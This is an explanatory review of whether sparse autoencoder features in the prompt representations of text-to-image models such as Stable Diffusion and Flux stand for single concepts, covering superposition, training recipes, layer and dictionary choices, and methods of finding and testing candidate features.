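# Do sparse autoencoder features in text-to-image prompt representations stand for single concepts?

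## Prompts, sparse autoencoders and what it means for a feature to have one concept

A text-to-image model draws a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Its text encoder first turns the prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers. These vectors are the prompt representation, and they guide a second part of the model, the image network, as it draws the picture. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, small neural network that rewrites each of these vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. A feature is one of these directions together with the number that gives its strength in a particular vector. Several research groups hold that a single feature stands for a single concept, such as winter or an art style, and call such a feature monosemantic. How far they are right depends a lot on what "stands for" means.

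### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model that much of the research uses, takes its text encoder from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match captions with images. The encoder splits a prompt into tokens. In the prompt "a tree with a bench in winter", each of the seven words is one token. *STEDiff* (2026) describes how CLIP then adds a start token before the words and an end token after them, and pads the sequence with more end tokens to a fixed length of 77. This prompt therefore gets 68 tokens of padding. Each token yields a vector of 768 numbers, so the prompt representation is a table of 77 rows and 768 columns.

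CLIP computes each vector only from its own token and the tokens before it. The vector for "tree" is therefore the same as it would be in "a tree on a beach", and it cannot contain information about winter. That information first appears in the vector for the last word, then passes into the vectors for the end token and all the padding. *STEDiff* found that a single end-token vector is enough to produce an image similar to the original.

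In other experiments, the words had a larger role. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) swapped the end tokens of two prompts. The end token largely fixed the overall shape of the picture, but the words still contributed attributes such as a blue colour. In *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), blocking the word vectors changed the image strongly, while blocking an equal number of padding vectors had almost no effect; the paper suggests that padding carries style and the words carry content. *Padding Tone* (2025) reports something similar for a newer model, Flux, in which the padding adds visual detail and the words carry most of the meaning. These results do not fit together perfectly, but in all of them information about a prompt spreads beyond the words that express it. A feature for winter may be active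 on tokens other than "winter", and editing only that word's vector leaves 69 later vectors unchanged.

The image network starts from random noise. In Stable Diffusion it is a U-Net, a network that shrinks and then re-enlarges its input, and it works on a compressed version of the image. At each step it predicts the remaining noise, and the program removes some of it. The prompt enters through cross-attention, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) added to the network so that it could take text as input. Each location in the unfinished image has a query vector, and each token vector supplies a key and a value. A token's weight depends on how well its key matches the query, and the location receives the weighted sum of the values. According to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), this happens at four resolutions, from 64 down to 8. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing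 with Cross Attention Control* (2022) plotted the weights as a map for each word, showing where a word such as "bear" influences the picture.

Models differ in their text encoders and image networks. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) added a second text encoder, which gives the image network longer vectors. Flux uses T5, an encoder in which each token's vector draws on the whole prompt, including the words after it, and its image network is a diffusion transformer instead of a U-Net. With the starting noise and settings fixed, the same prompt representation gives the same picture. This matters for every test of a feature, because an experimenter who changes only the vectors can attribute any difference in the picture to that change.

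### Why single neurons mix concepts

Many neurons in a network are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) mention a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A search for the concept of winter may therefore not find a single neuron whose value rises only when the prompt mentions winter.

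The standard explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in tiny networks that had to store five input properties in two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

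Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. The cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a property at full strength also produces a false signal about 31 percent as strong along each neighbouring direction. If the properties are rare, two of them seldom occur together, and a simple threshold removes the false signal. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A vector of 768 numbers could therefore hold many more than 768 concepts, with each number helping to represent a great many of them.

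Even without superposition, the individual coordinates of a prompt vector would be hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues point out that the coordinates of a word embedding, or of the running vector that passes from layer to layer in a transformer, have no special status. If we multiplied every vector by an invertible matrix and undid the multiplication in the next set of weights, the coordinates would be entirely different but the model would behave exactly as before. So there is little reason to expect the 412th number in a prompt vector to mean anything by itself, and if the vector represents a concept such as winter, it does so as a direction.

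Mixed neurons alone do not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that directions exactly at right angles also produce mixed neurons if they don't line up with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe another cause, using an example with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron is on for only one input and about 0.7 if it is on for two unrelated inputs, so training favours a mixed neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

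Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the famous examples of superposition were misreadings, and estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined neurons' contributions to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them.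 The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

This dispute concerns neurons inside language models. A prompt representation is a set of vectors without neurons of that kind, so even if Cammarata were entirely right, that wouldn't settle how to find the concepts in it. But we would have one less reason to expect an SAE to find them.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector

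An SAE works on one token vector at a time. Call the vector x, with d numbers, and let the SAE have n features, where n is several times d. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, made popular, two equations describe everything it does:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

The first equation is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset b from x, multiplies the result by a matrix E with one row per feature, and applies TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The output z is the list of activations. The second equation is the decoder. Its matrix D, called the dictionary, has one column per feature, and that column is the feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results, which gives x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimize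 the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² over a large collection of vectors.

An older version sets negative values to zero instead of using TopK, and adds a penalty λ‖z‖₁, proportional to the sum of the activations, to the loss. Gao and colleagues point out that the penalty pulls every activation towards zero, including the correct ones, and that the experimenter has to find a suitable λ by trial. With TopK, the experimenter chooses k directly.

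A toy example with three numbers per vector, five features and k = 2 shows the arithmetic. The labels are invented, the offset is zero, and each row of E equals the matching column of D. Let x = (2.0, 1.5, 0.1), and let x′ = (2.0, 1.0, 0.1) be the same vector with a slightly weaker bench component.

| Feature | Direction | Value for x | After TopK | Value for x′ | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
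| winter | (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| bench | (0, 1, 0) | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| fog | (0, 0, 1) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| snow | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1.28 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| sunset | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.82 | 0 | −0.52 | 0 |

For x, the SAE keeps winter and bench. The reconstruction is (2.0, 1.5, 0), and the squared error is 0.01. For x′, the SAE keeps winter and snow instead, because the snow direction overlaps with the winter direction. Winter alone gives snow a value of 1.28, which is larger than the value for bench. The reconstruction is (2.77, 0, 1.02), which omits the bench and makes the winter coordinate more than a third too high. The squared error rises to 2.44. Training reduces errors like this by changing the matrices, for instance by lowering the weight of the first coordinate in the encoder row for snow. After that change, the encoder row and the decoder column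 for snow are no longer the same.

The loss measures only how well a few directions rebuild a vector, not whether those directions match concepts. The hope is that the most efficient way to rebuild vectors is to give each real concept its own direction. But Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every vector perfectly by spreading its directions densely through the space, without finding any structure. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence about meaning. The loss also doesn't use the image, so the image can serve as an independent check on what a prompt feature means. Bricken and colleagues saw the same advantage in their language model, where training ignored a feature's later effects.

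### Two requirements, reading and writing

The word monosemantic often covers only half of what people want from it. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, define monosemantic neurons by a one-to-one correlation with the input features they relate to, which is a statement about when a unit is active. Bricken and colleagues ask for more. On their account a good decomposition lets us interpret the conditions under which each feature is active, and also the effect of changing it on later layers, and the second interpretation has to agree with the first. Carried over to text-to-image models, this gives two requirements for a feature and a concept C:

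1. Reading: the feature's activation exceeds a stated threshold only on prompts that express C.
2. Writing: with the prompt, the starting noise and all other settings fixed, changing the activation changes C in the image and changes nothing else.

A feature is monosemantic for C if it meets both conditions for the same C. Any other change in the image is an off-target change.

Under the reading requirement, a feature must be active only on prompts that contain its concept, but it need not be active on all of them. A feature that is active on half of all winter prompts and on no others still passes, though it covers the concept badly. The requirement rules out a label narrower than the feature, such as "snow" for a feature that is also active on rain, but it allows a label that is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop".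 An automated method gave the explanation "stop" a high score because it covered every case in which the feature was active, although it also covered many in which the feature was inactive.

A feature can meet one requirement and fail the other because the encoder row determines when it is active, the decoder column determines what it adds, and the training loss doesn't force the two to match. Suppose the winter feature has the encoder row (1, 0, 0), so that it responds only to the winter coordinate, but has the decoder column (0.8, −0.6, 0). Raising its activation by 2 on the vector x = (2.0, 1.5, 0.1) gives (3.6, 0.3, 0.1), which increases the winter coordinate but also removes most of the bench coordinate. Such a column could arise if benches were rare in the training set's winter prompts.

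The reverse also occurs, where a feature adds one concept but responds to more than one. If the feature has the encoder row (0.7, 0, 0.7) and the decoder column (1, 0, 0), raising its activation adds only winter, so an experimenter who looked only at edited images would conclude that it stands for a single concept. Yet a foggy summer prompt with the vector (0, 0, 2) gives it an activation of 1.4, so the feature can't be used to detect winter.

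Even a perfectly clean decoder column would not guarantee that a feature writes only one concept, because the requirement applies to the image, which the image network produces from the prompt representation. If that network was trained on photographs in which winter scenes are mostly rural, adding only winter to the representation may also remove a street from the background. The SAE would hardly be the cause, but the feature would still fail the requirement.

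### Why season, lighting and style are hard cases

When a concept is an object, it is fairly clear which part of the picture belongs to it. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the image network itself. They used segmentation software to outline a pig in one image and a bunny in another, then moved features from the first outline to the second. Any change outside such outlines can be counted as off-target. Winter has no such outline, since it can properly change the ground, the sky, trees, the colour of the light and people's clothes. When Kim and Ghadiyaram added "winter" to the prompt "tree with bench", the leaves disappeared, which most people would accept as part of winter. They also report that the style of the bench changed at higher strengths, which is harder to accept. Their edit used many features at once, so it doesn't test whether a single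 feature stands for winter. The writing requirement is definite only if somebody decides beforehand which consequences belong to the concept.

Such concepts also come in degrees: a scene can have a dusting of snow or a metre of it. Reading a feature therefore requires choosing a threshold, since a feature that is weakly active on "a chilly morning" may be detecting a little winter or making a mistake. Writing with a feature requires control over the strength of the edit. In *SAEdit*, Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) treat disentanglement, meaning that an edit leaves other attributes alone, and continuous control, meaning that its strength varies smoothly, as separate goals. They argue that words give poor control over strength because a prompt offers only coarse steps such as "a slight smile" and "a wide grin". Their measurements are mostly of human subjects, though they also show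 edits to the seasonal appearance of objects. A feature might change only the intended attribute at low strength but affect others at high strength, so a result at one strength is weak evidence about the rest.

Overlap between concepts is probably the worst difficulty. People who write "winter" often write "snow" as well, and "golden hour", the warm, low light just after sunrise and just before sunset, often appears with "sunset". If two concepts always appeared together in the training prompts and in the same proportion, one feature pointing in their combined direction would reconstruct the vectors exactly as well as two separate features. It would also use one of the k places instead of two, so the training loss favours merging them. The concepts are still distinct, since a bare tree under a grey sky can show winter without snow, a glacier has snow in July, and golden hour also comes in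 the morning. Only prompts that include one concept without the other can show which of the two a feature has picked up, and ordinary prompt collections contain few of them.

Winter may also be a convenient name for snow, bare branches, low sun and coats rather than a single concept. Elhage and colleagues faced a general version of this problem. They considered "cat" and "car" to be features and "cat+car" to be a mixture, but could not give a definition of a feature that they were confident in. Researchers can test a feature without such a definition if they list in advance what counts as the concept and what does not, then check the feature against that list.

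### A short history of the claim

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace SAEs back to work on sparse coding and dictionary learning from the 1990s. The claim that SAE features stand for single concepts took its current form in October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They used 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. After studying 4,096 of these features closely, they argued that the typical feature was interpretable. By June 2024, Gao and colleagues had trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations.

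Researchers applied SAEs to images in the same year. Some trained them on the vectors that CLIP produces for pictures and found features for dog breeds, times of day and emotions. Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs on the image network of SDXL Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion, and described their study as the first to use SAEs to interpret text-to-image diffusion models. Their SAEs take as input what the network computes at each location in the picture, so the features already concern visible content.

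Kim and Ghadiyaram extended SAEs to prompt representations in January 2025, training them on inner layers of the CLIP text encoder. Later that year, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, also steered Stable Diffusion through its text encoder, and Kamenetsky and colleagues steered Flux through T5. Kim and Ghadiyaram kept the vocabulary of 2023, writing that each hidden unit of their trained SAE corresponds to an isolated monosemantic concept. To steer an image, however, they encode a phrase such as "winter" and add all of its active features together.

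## Training a sparse autoencoder on prompt representations

Training an SAE on prompt representations takes little compute. In *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with more than half a million features in 56 minutes on one H100 processor. They built it to stop Stable Diffusion from drawing certain celebrities and imitating certain artists. Choosing the encoder, the layer, the training prompts and the dictionary size is harder, because each choice affects how likely a feature is to represent a single concept.

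| Recipe | Encoder and layer | Features | Active per token (k) | Training texts | Features per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Ghadiyaram, unsafe content | CLIP, layer 10 of 12 | 3,072 | 32 | 4,703 (I2P) | 0.65 |
| Kim and Ghadiyaram, styles | CLIP, layer 11 of 12 | 49,152 | 64 | about 4,000 | 12 |
| Kim and Ghadiyaram, SDXL Turbo | two CLIP-type encoders, layers 11 of 12 and 29 of 32 | 32,768 | 64 | 4,703 (I2P) | 7 |
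| Kim and Ghadiyaram, Flux | T5-XXL, layer 23 of 24 | 65,536 | 64 | 4,703 (I2P) | 14 |
| Tian and colleagues | CLIP, layer 8 (numbered from 0) | 524,288 | 64 | 57,000 | 9 |
| Kamenetsky and colleagues | T5-XXL, output | 65,536 | 300 | 12 million | 0.005 |
| Olson and colleagues | Stable Diffusion's text encoder, penultimate layer | not reported | not reported | "large corpus" | unknown |

I2P is a collection of real user prompts that are likely to produce inappropriate images. For the style SAE, Kim and Ghadiyaram had ChatGPT write 100 prompts for each of 40 photographic styles, such as black-and-white and minimalist. Tian and colleagues put 200 celebrity names into 100 sentence templates and 200 artists' names into 35 templates, then added 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

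### The encoder and the layer

Many image networks use the same few text encoders, so one SAE can serve several models. Kim and Ghadiyaram give this as a reason to work on the encoder, and Kamenetsky and colleagues applied directions from one T5 SAE to both Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Findings about which prompts activate a feature carry over between models that share an encoder, because they depend on the encoder alone. But what the feature changes in the picture also depends on the image network, so an experimenter has to repeat the writing test for each model.

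The encoder also determines how much information the SAE has to separate in each vector. In T5, unlike in CLIP, the vector for "tree" in "a tree in winter" can contain information about winter, so a feature that is active on it may mix the object with its season. T5-XXL has more room to keep the two apart because its vectors have 4,096 dimensions, compared with 768 in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Stable Diffusion 3.5 combines three encoders. When Olson and colleagues trained an SAE on the encoders' full output, many of the features it learned had no clear meaning. They attribute the difficulty of steering this model to its complex architecture, but an SAE trained on all three encoders at once cannot show which one is responsible.

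Each transformer block in an encoder updates a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and an SAE can take that vector as input after any block. Kim and Ghadiyaram compared SAEs with 3,072 features at different layers of CLIP. They used the SAEs to steer Stable Diffusion away from violence and counted the images in which a detector still found it. The share was between 82 and 86 percent at layers 4, 6 and 8, and about 44 percent at layers 10 and 12. The test set has 750 prompts, so the gap between layers 8 and 10 is about 300 images, while the difference between layers 10 and 12 (43.73 against 43.86 percent) is a single image.

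For nudity, layer 10 also gave the lowest share, 0.36 percent, but the choice of layer mattered less. The worst layer left 3.85 percent, compared with 17.8 percent without steering. Kim and Ghadiyaram suggest that later layers hold more complex meaning, which fits the violence result well. But each of these edits used many features together, so removing violence effectively at one layer doesn't show that the layer has one feature for violence.

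Tian and colleagues found no such sharp drop. At every depth, their SAE correctly recognised at least 96 percent of the prompts that did not mention a target celebrity or artist. The edited images varied more with depth. Edits at layers 2 to 4 sometimes failed to remove nudity, while edits at layers 6 to 10 removed a celebrity but kept the setting, such as an oil painting. Those later layers seemed to work badly for removing an artist's style, because the model then produced a photograph of a person although the original picture contained no people.

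Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, made the layer something that training chooses. They worked on text-to-video models, with an SAE inside the T5 encoder, and wrote prompts that contain a concept alongside related prompts that do not. Features that are active on the second set get a high "shared" weight, and the rest get a high "specific" weight. With S_uni as the total activation under the shared weights and S_spe as the total under the specific weights, the method looks for the layer that minimises

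log(1 + S_uni / S_spe)

The score is 0.69 when the shared and specific totals are equal, and about 0.10 when the shared total is a tenth of the specific one. Xie and colleagues found that different concepts separate best at different depths, and that erasing at another depth often removed a broad category but missed the finer concept. Their score adds up activation over many features, so it cannot show that any one feature is monosemantic. But it gives a reason to doubt that one layer suits winter, golden hour and a painter's style equally well. An experimenter who finds no clean winter feature at layer 10 should try another layer before concluding that none exists.

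Training on an inner layer also makes the result of a writing test depend on later blocks as well as on the feature's direction. A change at layer 10 of CLIP passes through two more blocks, which can alter it and copy it to later tokens before it reaches the image network. Kamenetsky and colleagues avoided this problem by training on the encoder's final output, which is what the image network receives.

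### One token at a time, or the whole prompt

All the recipes in the table train the SAE on individual token vectors, with no record of which vectors came from the same prompt. This gives many training examples per prompt and lets one feature represent a concept wherever it appears in the sentence. But the SAE can detect a concept such as winter only in the vectors that encode it, and those may belong to other words in the prompt.

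In CLIP, for example, the vector for "golden" cannot distinguish "golden hour" from "golden retriever", so the concept of golden hour appears at "hour" at the earliest. *Follow the Flow* (2025) asks whether the meaning of a phrase is concentrated in one or two of its tokens and, separately, whether those tokens also take in meaning from neighbouring phrases. Mixing from neighbouring text affects even short prompts. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) points out that in "An image of Church", the vector for "Church" also carries weak information from the words around it, and offers this as one explanation for small unwanted changes after an edit.

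How much a word's own vector matters depends on the kind of concept. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* swapped end tokens and found that the word "leather" could still affect the picture but "chair" could not, because a new object conflicts with the shape the end token has fixed, while a new texture does not. Lighting might behave like a texture. Winter is less certain because it can also change shapes, by removing leaves or adding snow.

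Kamenetsky and colleagues say they do not know beforehand which tokens hold a concept. When they compare two prompts, they take each feature's highest activation over all the words. This catches a winter feature that is active on "tree" or "bench" instead of "winter", but it discards where the feature was active.

The main practical question is whether to include padding. Kamenetsky and colleagues left it out. Tian and colleagues apparently left out most of it, as their batches of 50 prompts gave about 1,000 vectors, or 20 per prompt instead of 77. In CLIP, leaving out padding removes vectors that carry information about the complete prompt. But if it is included, a short prompt contributes dozens of similar vectors that each describe the whole scene, and a feature for "bench in winter" reduces the error on all of them at once. I therefore expect padding to encourage merged features, though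 none of these recipes tests this.

The alternative is to treat the whole prompt as one vector. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) did this for Stable Diffusion 3.5, where a prompt's vectors, laid end to end, contain about 1.3 million numbers. They chose the concepts in advance and gave each one, such as blond hair or holding a gun, its own block of ten numbers. The block is zero for every prompt without the concept and has the same learned values for every prompt with it. Training adjusts these values and a decoder to reproduce about 1,500 prompt representations. Because the blocks are assigned in advance, the method doesn't rely on an encoder to find the concepts, and a concept cannot be spread across unrelated features.

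This solves the problem of where in the prompt winter is stored, but the decoder needs 13 million numbers for each concept and has only 1,500 examples to learn them from. A word that moves from third to eighth place also occupies different coordinates. The paper's example prompts hardly test the effect of such moves, because they all follow nearly the same order, from hair and eyes to place, clothes and object. The experimenters also assigned the label "blond hair" to its block themselves, so the label doesn't establish that the block changes only hair. That still has to be tested on images, and El Harzli and colleagues acknowledge that their edits sometimes altered other things.

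### Small corpora and large dictionaries

An SAE can learn to separate two concepts only if some of its training prompts contain one without the other. The reconstruction loss determines what the dictionary represents, as *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) points out, and it favours frequent content. Of the 12 million prompts that Kamenetsky and colleagues used, 10 million are captions about people, which suits their edits of smiles and ages better than a search for features that represent seasons. Kim and Ghadiyaram chose I2P for its unsafe content, but noticed that it also contains descriptions such as "winter" and "full shot", and believe that their SAE learned these concepts from those prompts. If most of the winter prompts in I2P also mention snow, the SAE may have merged winter and snow into one feature.

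The smaller corpora also repeat many times during training. The number of repeats is unclear for Kim and Ghadiyaram because their figures disagree. They report 10,000 training steps with a batch size of 4,096, which makes 41 million vectors if the batch size counts tokens, but they also report a total of 400 million tokens, which would take about 98,000 steps. The number of passes also depends on whether they included padding, so the table gives results for all 77 vectors per prompt and for 20, the approximate number in Tian and colleagues' batches.

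| Corpus | Vectors per prompt | Passes at 41 million | Passes at 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, 4,703 prompts | 77 | 113 | 1,105 |
| I2P, 4,703 prompts | 20 | 435 | 4,253 |
| Styles, 4,000 prompts | 77 | 133 | 1,299 |
| Styles, 4,000 prompts | 20 | 512 | 5,000 |

Even by the lowest estimate, the SAE was trained on every prompt more than a hundred times. The style SAE has 49,152 features for 4,000 prompts, or about 12 for each, which is enough to give individual phrases their own directions. Repetition alone would do little harm to a small dictionary, because it would have to reuse its features.

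Suppose three of the hundred sepia prompts describe an old railway station. After the word "station", their CLIP vectors can contain both the style and the place. A feature that points in the combined direction reconstructs all three vectors well and uses only one of the k features allowed. An experimenter who looks up the prompts that activate it most strongly finds three prompts for sepia photographs and labels the feature "sepia". The error goes unnoticed until somebody tries a prompt for a colour photograph of a railway station, which may also activate the feature, or adds the feature to a portrait and gets a platform in the background.

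Texts can also be less varied than their number suggests. In a template such as "a portrait of [name]", the CLIP vectors for "a", "portrait" and "of" are identical for all 200 names. Tian and colleagues therefore have fewer distinct vectors than 57,000 varied texts would give them, and their autoencoder has more than nine times as many features as there are texts.

Each vector has k active features, so a feature is usually active on more than one vector. On average, a feature is active k × (number of vectors) / (number of features) times per pass. This is about 140 times for Tian and colleagues and about 3.7 million for Kamenetsky and colleagues. For the style SAE it is about 400 if padding is included, but six prompts could supply all of these if the feature were active on every vector in them. Rare features are active far less often than average. These figures show that memorised phrases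 are possible in the small corpora, but not that they are common.

Studies that directly compared dictionary sizes found different results. Kim and Ghadiyaram tested dictionaries of 3,072 to 49,152 features on I2P. The smallest left nudity in 0.36 percent of images and the largest in 0.53 percent, a difference of about eight images if each prompt produced one. Tian and colleagues tested dictionaries of 32,768 to 524,288 features and found that the larger ones better distinguished the target celebrities and artists from other concepts. They suggest that a larger dictionary learns finer features. But a celebrity's name is a fixed phrase, so memorising phrases would help with this task, though it would not help the dictionary learn a feature for winter that works in any sentence.

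Success on new prompts is weaker evidence against memorisation than it seems. Kim and Ghadiyaram's I2P SAE also removed nudity from prompts in other collections, but they steered with all the features that a phrase activates. Thousands of directions in a 768-dimensional space can combine to approximate a vector for "winter" even if none of them represents winter on its own.

### How many features are active, and how some die

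The choice of k affects the two main ways a feature can fail to represent a single concept. With a small k, the SAE has to represent a whole scene with few features, so it may use one feature for both winter and snow. With a large k, it can use separate features for them, but it can also split winter across several features that each make a small correction. The published values are 32, 64 and 300 per token. The 300 used for T5 and the 64 used for CLIP are similar shares of their vectors' dimensions, about 7 and 8 percent. None of these papers compares values of k on prompt vectors while holding everything else constant, so there is no measured best value for single-concept features.

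A fixed k also gives "of" as many active features as "winter", although "of" probably needs fewer. Kamenetsky and colleagues describe a variant called BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch. Some tokens can then have more active features than others, as long as the average stays at k. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch, so a prompt's features no longer depend on which other prompts are processed with it.

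With TopK, a feature whose activation is not among the k largest adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the training step does not update its direction. If the feature never gets into the top k again, it becomes a dead feature. A dictionary with 49,152 columns may therefore have far fewer features in use.

The usual remedy gives dead features a separate task. After the main features have produced the reconstruction x̂, the error e = x − x̂ remains. Kim and Ghadiyaram select 256 dead features, let them produce their own reconstruction ê of that error, and train on

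‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖², with α = 1/32

The second term trains the dead features to reconstruct what the other features have missed, until some of them have large enough activations to enter the top k. Tian and colleagues use the same two numbers. Kim and Ghadiyaram also reset every decoder column to length 1 after each update, so that the SAE can't shrink an activation by lengthening the matching column.

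Reviving features can help or harm monosemanticity. In a large and varied corpus, the remaining error may contain a rare concept, such as a particular kind of light, that should have its own feature. But after hundreds of passes through 4,000 prompts, much of the remaining error may be specific to individual prompts, and the revived features would then learn those specifics.

### What reconstruction error and sparsity can reveal

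Reconstruction error measures how much of a vector the features fail to account for. A high error is a clear warning, since a concept in the missing part has no feature. Concepts can also be missing when the error is low, because it measures the length of the missing part and not its importance to the picture. A component with a fifth of the vector's length accounts for only 4 percent of its squared length, so an SAE that misses 5 percent could miss that component entirely, even if it represents the lighting.

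The error also matters when an experimenter replaces a vector with its reconstruction, because the picture can then change before anyone has edited a feature. Tian and colleagues noticed this risk, so they pass on the original vector when a prompt does not contain a target concept. Kim and Ghadiyaram add their change to the original vector, which keeps the part the SAE missed. Comparing the error on training prompts with the error on new ones would also be useful, since a large gap is a sign of memorisation.

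Sparsity is less informative because, with TopK, the experimenter chooses the number of active features, here 64. How often each feature is active across a corpus is more informative. A feature that is active on half of all tokens can hardly stand for a specific concept such as winter, and one that is active on a single phrase may have memorised it. Tian and colleagues found that features in their smaller dictionaries were active more often. These features could stand for broader concepts or for mixtures of concepts, and frequency alone cannot distinguish the two.

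Both measures can look perfect even when an SAE has learned no useful concepts, as with the infinitely wide SAE with k = 1. In a small corpus, one feature for every distinct vector is enough for this to happen. Xie and colleagues make a related argument that a layer that preserves general information well may still separate a concept poorly from everything else. *TEVI* (2026), which trains SAEs on CLIP embeddings, first rejects settings with a high reconstruction error or many dead features, then chooses among the rest by a separate score for monosemanticity.

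## Finding a candidate feature and testing which prompts activate it

A trained SAE's features are numbered but not labelled, so an experimenter who wants a feature for winter must choose among thousands. Neither reconstruction error nor sparsity narrows the choice. The experimenter first searches for a few candidates, then tests whether a candidate meets the reading requirement. The test needs new prompts because every search method favours features that look cleaner than they are.

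### Reading the strongest examples

The simplest way to find a candidate feature is to run the SAE over a large collection of prompts and list, for each feature, the prompts with the highest activations. If a feature's list includes "winter wonderland", "cabin in winter" and "winter forest at dusk", it is a candidate for the concept of winter. If the encoder is CLIP and padding is included, a single prompt could fill the whole list, because its padding vectors are so similar to each other. Keeping only the highest activation from each prompt prevents this.

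The weakness of this method is that the strongest examples fit a single concept better than the rest do. The more closely a vector matches the feature's encoder row, the higher the activation, so a feature most active on "winter forest" may also be weakly active on "cold", "white", "Christmas" and "pale sky". If it is active on 5,000 prompts, a list of the top 20 covers 0.4 percent of them. Drawing ten examples from each tenth of the activation range would give a fairer picture.

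*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) points out that even a complete list of the prompts that activate a feature doesn't show which relevant prompts fail to activate it. A feature whose activating prompts are all about winter might still be inactive on half of all winter prompts.

### Comparing prompts that differ only in the concept

The experimenter can also start from the concept and compare a source prompt, "a tree with a bench", with a target prompt, "a tree with a bench in winter". Kamenetsky and colleagues take each feature's highest activation in both prompts and compute a ratio:

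R = (highest activation in target) / (highest activation in source + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They divide every ratio by the largest one and keep the features whose normalized ratio exceeds a threshold ρ between 0 and 1.

A ratio can overrate weakly active features. Suppose ε is 0.01, one feature's activation rises from 0.50 to 4.00, and another's rises from 0 to 0.10. The ratios are 7.8 and 10, so with ρ = 0.8 the method keeps the weak feature and drops the strong one. Ranking by the difference in activation would put the strong feature first, at 3.50 versus 0.10.

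Using many pairs reduces the effect of such accidents. Kamenetsky and colleagues have a language model write pairs that add the same attribute in different settings, such as "man on the beach" and "happy man on the beach", or "man eating cake" and "happy man eating cake". Each pair gives a direction, and a singular value decomposition extracts the component that the directions share most strongly. The result is a weighted group of features, which suits their aim of editing pictures. Someone looking for a single feature could instead count the pairs in which each feature passes the threshold, and prefer one that passes in 46 of 50 pairs to one that passes in 12.

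Adding more pairs does not remove the main bias, which is that the prompts differ in wording as well as meaning. Both target prompts above contain the word "happy", so a feature that detects this word would pass the test with both. Adding "in winter" also makes the prompt longer and gives it another prepositional phrase. This could matter, since *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAE features of sentence embeddings match syntactic categories as well as semantic ones. Testing "a tree with a bench in Paris" helps show whether the feature responds to the grammar, because the prompt has the same structure but no season. Testing "a frosted tree with a bench, late January" helps show whether the feature depends on the word "winter", because the prompt describes the season without using that word.

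### Letting a language model name the features

A language model can also read the examples and write a label for every feature, and the experimenter can then search the labels for "winter". Tian, Tian and Hu describe the usual procedure, in which a second language model then uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in new text. Automatic labelling is the only practical way to survey a whole dictionary, but the labels inherit the bias of the examples and are often too broad. For example, a feature for the first snow on city streets might get the label "winter". When Tian, Tian and Hu asked a model to write new texts like a feature's examples, adding an automatic description made the texts less likely to activate the feature. They attribute this to descriptions that are sometimes too general.

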